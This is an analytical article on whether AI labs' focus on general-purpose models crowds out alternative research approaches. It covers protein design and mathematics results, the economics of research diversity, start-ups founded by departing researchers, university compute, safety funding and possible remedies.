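AI labs that concentrate on general-purpose models have made progress in many fields at once, including protein design and mathematics. But if several labs back the same approach, good ideas may go untested unless someone outside them has the money and chips to test them. Former lab researchers have raised billions of dollars for new companies since 2024. Universities have much less money, and some subjects are unlikely to attract investors.

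### The case for concentration

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped lead DeepMind's Edmonton office, made the best-known argument for general methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but simpler methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. If the pattern continues, a lab with a specialist team for each subject will keep paying for work that larger general models make unnecessary.

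Sutton argued for general learning methods, not for language models in particular. He has since said that language models are the wrong starting point because they learn from human text instead of from their own experience.

Large experiments also need pooled compute. A lab with about $370 million, enough for one training run the size of GPT-4.5's, could instead give ten teams $37 million each, but none of them could test an idea at full size. An improvement to the shared model also helps every product and research project that uses it. Even Langford accepts that the benefit of a larger model is easier to forecast than that of a new design.

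Paying customers can also help research by showing a lab what people want to ask, which a lab with no users would have to guess. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, used requests that customers had sent to the company's paid service. People wrote good answers to some requests and ranked the model's answers to others. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

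### Protein design and mathematics

OpenAI's protein research shows how quickly a general model can take on work done by a specialized one. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a language model trained specifically on proteins. In November 2026, the company's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code.

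In one case, the model had to design a small protein that would attach to IL-7Rα, part of a receptor on immune cells. It proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support this interaction. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) describes this example and the laboratory tests, which OpenAI ran with the protein company Onava.

In the first test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to make. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a 19% success rate, though some of its targets were different. IL-17A accounted for 18 of GPT-6.2's 35 successes and TrkA for only one, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*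 (2026).

The models did better when they started from an existing protein. They redesigned the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound to the target. In another test, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies could still bind.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialised programs on a computer:

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised program |
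|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% (unreleased internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a chosen overall shape | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

These results support the case for concentration, because OpenAI did not have to build a separate model for each task. But it used specialised models to prepare the designs for the laboratory, so the binding rate reflects both general and specialised tools. The strongest results on the computer tests mostly came from a model OpenAI has not released, and some of the models may have memorised test answers during training. Binding is only the first requirement for a drug, which must also be safe and have the right effect in the body.

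The general models remain weak at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold performs. OpenAI still needed specialised prediction tools to screen its candidates. If every lab stopped developing such tools because general models were improving, the general models might lose some of the tools they depend on.

Mathematics provides stronger evidence that a general model can replace a specialised system. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion geometry system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into formal code, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard while working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

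AI then moved from contest problems to research problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In December, an internal Anthropic model found a five-page counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. The mathematics site *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026) reports that a formal version of the counterexample passed computer proof checkers.

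Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. AI can make many attempts and learn from them, as it did in Go. The Yang–Mills proof also depended on years of human research. The outside experts who accepted the proof said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited that research.

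### What a concentrated field may miss

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, companies racing one another tend to crowd onto the same problems. In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), the MIT economist Acemoglu identified another reason why research has too little variety. A company that improves a technology people use today can sell the result immediately. If it improves one that people won't want for ten years, someone else will probably have produced a better version by then. The later inventor benefits from the early work, but the company that paid for it may earn nothing.

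Suppose the newest version of a technology earns the company that invented it 10 a year, and each year there is a 1 in 5 chance that a rival replaces it. Ignoring interest, an improvement to today's technology earns an average of 50 over its life. An early version of an alternative that nobody will buy for ten years has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of still being the newest when sales begin, so its expected earnings are about 5. The company would therefore choose to improve today's technology even if work on the alternative helped later inventors several times as much.

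Acemoglu gave clean energy as an example in MIT News' *The world is in the market for some clean-energy breakthroughs*. He explained that companies had done too little research on replacements for fossil fuels, even though people had known about the environmental damage for decades. In his model, researchers with unusual interests or beliefs partly correct the problem, because some of them work on alternatives even when other work would be more profitable. A lab that loses people such as LeCun and Tworek therefore loses some of this correction. The model fits AI less well when a lab can keep an early discovery secret until it becomes useful.

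In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can also win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. Researchers had worked out most of the methods behind deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became practical at large scale only after people adapted graphics chips designed for video games.

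Today's AI chips are very good at the large matrix multiplications that Transformers use. A different design may need new software, or even new chips, before it can compete fairly. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a design for recognising objects that ran poorly on the usual hardware. If a lab compares that design with a Transformer on the same chips, the result partly reflects the engineering already done for Transformers. The comparison is still useful to a manager who has to choose what will work on the lab's chips.

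All the leading labs build large Transformers and train them on similar data, so they may share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This shows that having several companies gives less protection against mistakes than it might seem, though it doesn't show that every lab's research plan has the same flaw.

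Whether labs should try different approaches depends on how much less likely the alternatives are to work. Suppose five labs all use one approach that has an 80% chance of solving a problem, and that they succeed or fail together. If each instead tried a different, independent approach with a 50% chance, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. If the alternatives had only a 20% chance each, the field's chance of success would fall to 67%. In this example, spreading out is better as long as each alternative has more than about a 27.5% chance. Much of the argument about concentration is over how likely the alternatives are to work, and LeCun and OpenAI's chief scientist would give very different estimates.

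Evidence from other sciences suggests that crowded fields adopt new ideas less readily. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Chu and Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of its citations went to papers that were already highly cited, and new papers were less likely to become highly cited. Citations measure attention more than progress, however, and AI has advanced very quickly while its labs have concentrated on one approach. If that concentration has slowed AI, it has done so only relative to the even faster progress a broader field would have made, which nobody has been able to observe.

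### How language models began

People who want labs to keep exploring often point out that language models began as a side project. OpenAI's early papers mostly support this, although language was one of its official goals from 2016.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one unit inside the model tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although they had not trained the model to do this. Training took a month on four graphics chips. The following year, Radford and three colleagues built the first GPT model, which took a month to train on eight chips.

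The first GPT took about 0.96 petaflop/s-days of computation. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, took about 770, roughly 800 times as much. A manager judging by the company's compute budget in 2018 would have expected games to matter more to its future than language models.

Calling the GPT work a "side project" is a slight exaggeration, since Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and helped write both papers. And the Google researchers who invented the Transformer were working on translation, which was already a Google product. But the GPT work was small and wasn't tied to a product, and it survived because a few researchers could get a handful of chips for a month.

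An experiment like the one in the original Transformer paper would still be cheap. The paper's largest model trained for three and a half days on eight chips, or 672 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,300 at $2 per chip-hour. The expensive part now comes later, when researchers must show that an idea improves a large model that thousands of people have spent years refining. Labs can therefore afford many initial experiments but only a few of these later tests.

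### Companies founded by departing researchers

Several well-known researchers have left large labs to pursue work they thought was too difficult to do there, or that the labs had given too little support. They have raised enough money to have funded all of OpenAI in its early years.

| Company | Best-known founder | Main aim | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, formerly of Google | AI that helps automate research in machine learning, science and engineering | $1.2 billion |
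| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Models that learn how the physical world works | about $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of DeepMind | AI that learns from its own trial and error | about $1.1 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | Safe superintelligence, with no other product planned first | about $3 billion |
| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI | Continual learning and alternatives to the Transformer | $100 million in its first round |

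LeCun and Silver are continuing work on ideas that their former employers had moved away from. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds on his research at FAIR into models that predict what will happen in a scene without generating every pixel. Silver led the AlphaGo project, and his company is returning to reinforcement learning as the main way for AI to gain knowledge, relying less on human text.

Tworek's company also plans to try something different from the large labs by developing new learning algorithms and designs that improve faster than Transformers as they grow, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Tworek wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. He was reportedly seeking between $500 million and $1 billion (The Decoder, *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*), but his first round brought in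 $100 million. Sacra's *Core Automation* lists the chip company Nvidia among the investors. By August the start-up was looking for up to $500 million more, according to a regulatory filing reported by Axios (2026).

Dean started Discovery Loop in August 2026 with co-founders including Oriol Vinyals, who had helped lead Gemini, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) writes that the company has 43 people and has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. He says its staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere, but does not explain how he measured this. The number of loops is also weak evidence that any of them found something important.

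Core Automation's goal is less unusual than its team. It wants to begin by automating its own research, and OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to automate AI research. A new company can broaden the field by using a different method, but four companies with the same goal may duplicate a lot of work.

Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop from the start and will supply it with cloud computing (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The arrangement resembles Xerox's dealings with companies that left PARC, except that Xerox gave up most of the profit when it let them go. Alphabet can share in any success without taking chips and managers' attention away from Gemini. It also has some influence over a possible rival, because Discovery Loop will depend on Alphabet for compute.

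The new companies have far less compute than the labs their founders left. If Discovery Loop spent half of its $1.2 billion renting chips at $2 an hour each, it could run about 11,400 chips continuously for three years. The full $1.2 billion would cover less than a month of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at its rate in the first half of 2026. The funding in the table totals about $6.4 billion, which is less than Anthropic spent in those six months.

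Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the gap in research compute between large AI companies and smaller ones is smaller than it looks, because large companies must use many of their chips to serve customers and divide their research among more products. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both use most of their compute for research and development. Sutskever also argued, more convincingly, that a company doesn't need the largest computer in the world to show that a new idea works. His own early language-model research is a good example.

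Investors have also supported newer researchers. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to build AI that learns from far less data. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more efficient than today's models. It is considering replacing gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a neural network during training. One of its investors is GV, Alphabet's venture fund, so Google's owner is again funding outsiders whose ideas compete with its main approach.

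Robot start-ups can often raise money too, because their customers may see results sooner. Tutor Intelligence, which charges for its robots by the hour or by the item they pick, raised $75 million in November 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Tutor Intelligence raises $75M from a16z for robots paid by the hour*. Machenta, which wants robots to learn a task from a single demonstration, raised $40 million. Dina (2026) reports in *Machenta’s $40M seed bets robots can learn without real-world data* that the company is trying to avoid the expensive data collection that contributed to OpenAI's first exit from robotics.

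A start-up may narrow its research for the same reasons its founders' former employers did. According to Axios, Dean told The New York Times that a company outside the stock market could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. OpenAI's founders said something similar in 2015, but needed investors within four years. Venture investors can wait several years for a profit, but they still expect one, and a company with something to sell will find it easier to raise its next round of funding.

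### What universities can afford

Universities can continue research that has no obvious customer, but usually not when it needs thousands of chips. In 2023, a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computers, data and software. That is about $433 million a year, or 5% of what OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2025. The National Science Foundation began with a much smaller pilot programme in January 2024.

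Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, which researchers across the country have to share. Renting that many chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $95 million a year, or roughly 1% of OpenAI's projected research compute budget. Germany's JUPITER has more than four times as many chips, but it also serves climate scientists, physicists and others.

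Better methods let academics do more with the chips they have. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of a billion-parameter language model on four chips in 18 days. The original took 64 chips three days, so the copy used 72 chip-days instead of 192 but took six times as long. A model this size is good enough for testing many ideas about how models learn, but it is tiny by the standards of a frontier lab.

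Some inexpensive university research has improved the largest models. In 2022, researchers at Stanford developed FlashAttention, which speeds up Transformers by moving data around a chip more efficiently. The next year, another Stanford group published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train models on human preferences, which Meta later used for Llama 3. A small group could test either method, and a company could then use it at a much larger scale.

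This division of labour works less well for a method that shows its value only in a very large model. A university can ask a company to test such a method, but the company has little reason to do so unless it expects to use the result. The academics also have to publish before they know whether the method works at that scale, and if the company keeps its results secret, they may never find out.

Academics can also take up specialised work that labs have already shown to be useful. After AlphaFold 3 appeared in 2024, researchers at MIT built Boltz-1, an open program with similar accuracy that companies could use for free. Randolph notes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that people have used AlphaFold's predictions in work on a malaria vaccine and more resilient crops. Thousands of biologists therefore had a reason to keep such tools going. Fewer people would volunteer to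 continue a dropped project that had few users outside the lab.

### Research that investors may not fund

Safety theory is much harder to turn into a company. A proof that a certain kind of AI system would never deceive its operators could be extremely valuable, but its discoverer would struggle to charge for it once other people had read it, which is the problem Arrow identified with selling knowledge. Research on how governments should respond to AI, or on accidents involving several companies' systems, is hard to sell for the same reason.

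Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is a partial exception. Investors gave it about $3 billion, but they can hope to own part of an extremely capable AI system as well as the theory that makes it safe. Interpretability has also attracted some private money. Goodfire, a start-up that sells tools for examining models, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic. Customers can use these tools to find faults in their own models, which they could not do with a general theory of deception.

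Donors and governments pay for much of the rest. In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research, and Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment. Discovery Loop raised 30 times what Open Philanthropy offered in a single funding round. The comparison is a little unfair because theoretical work needs fewer chips, and $40 million can support many mathematicians. But experiments on current models are expensive, and outside researchers often need a lab's permission to examine the most capable ones.

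### Remedies

A lab could set aside a fixed budget for exploratory research and let someone outside the product teams decide how to spend it. OpenAI's 20% pledge to its superalignment team is a discouraging example, but it is a weak test of a properly designed budget because the pledge was vaguely worded and had no outside check. Bell Labs is a more encouraging example because telephone revenue supported its research for decades, but that revenue came from a regulated monopoly, which no AI lab has.

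Medical research offers better evidence that long, secure funding changes what scientists do. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute supported people for years at a time and tolerated early failure. Its scientists produced almost twice as many papers that reached the top 1% by citations, but also more papers that hardly anyone cited, as would be expected if they were taking more risks. However, the institute chose its scientists carefully, and the study could not rule out that it had picked people who were already about to do their best work.

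A different legal form may give managers more freedom, but it does not require them to fund any particular research. Anthropic and Discovery Loop have chosen to be public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company could use that freedom to protect an unprofitable research line, or they could decide that a better general-purpose model would serve the public more. A trust that appoints directors has the same weakness unless its rules cover research. OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company when the superalignment team was asking for its promised share of compute, but the board did not secure that share.

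Public and philanthropic money can support work before companies want it. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which relies on governments and donors, began funding a programme on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton in 2004, when most AI researchers preferred other methods. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio took part, and the three later shared a Turing Award for the work on deep learning that today's labs depend on. For each such success, many other programmes may have supported ideas that were unpopular for good reason, so one case cannot show how well such funding works on average.

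*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and two colleagues, 2019) provides a broader estimate. It found that an extra $10 million of American government funding for medical research led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. Public research in that field therefore added to what companies did instead of replacing it. AI companies patent much less of what they learn and hire many of the best academics, so the effect could be quite different in AI.

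OpenAI's foundation could become one of the largest funders of outside research. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to work on health and on making society more resilient to AI, without giving a timetable. But much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it would have less to give if the company's value fell. Its funding could therefore shrink when the industry is short of money, which is when some research needs support most.

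The easiest remedy is for a lab to release a project's code, data and failed results when it closes the project. For example, after OpenAI stopped maintaining Gym, its open-source toolkit for reinforcement learning, outside developers took over, and a non-profit called the Farama Foundation now publishes a successor, Gymnasium. Releasing old work takes much less work than continuing it, and it saves others from repeating mistakes. However, a lab will be less willing to release anything that would help a rival improve its main model, and code cannot replace the practical knowledge of a team whose members have left for different employers.
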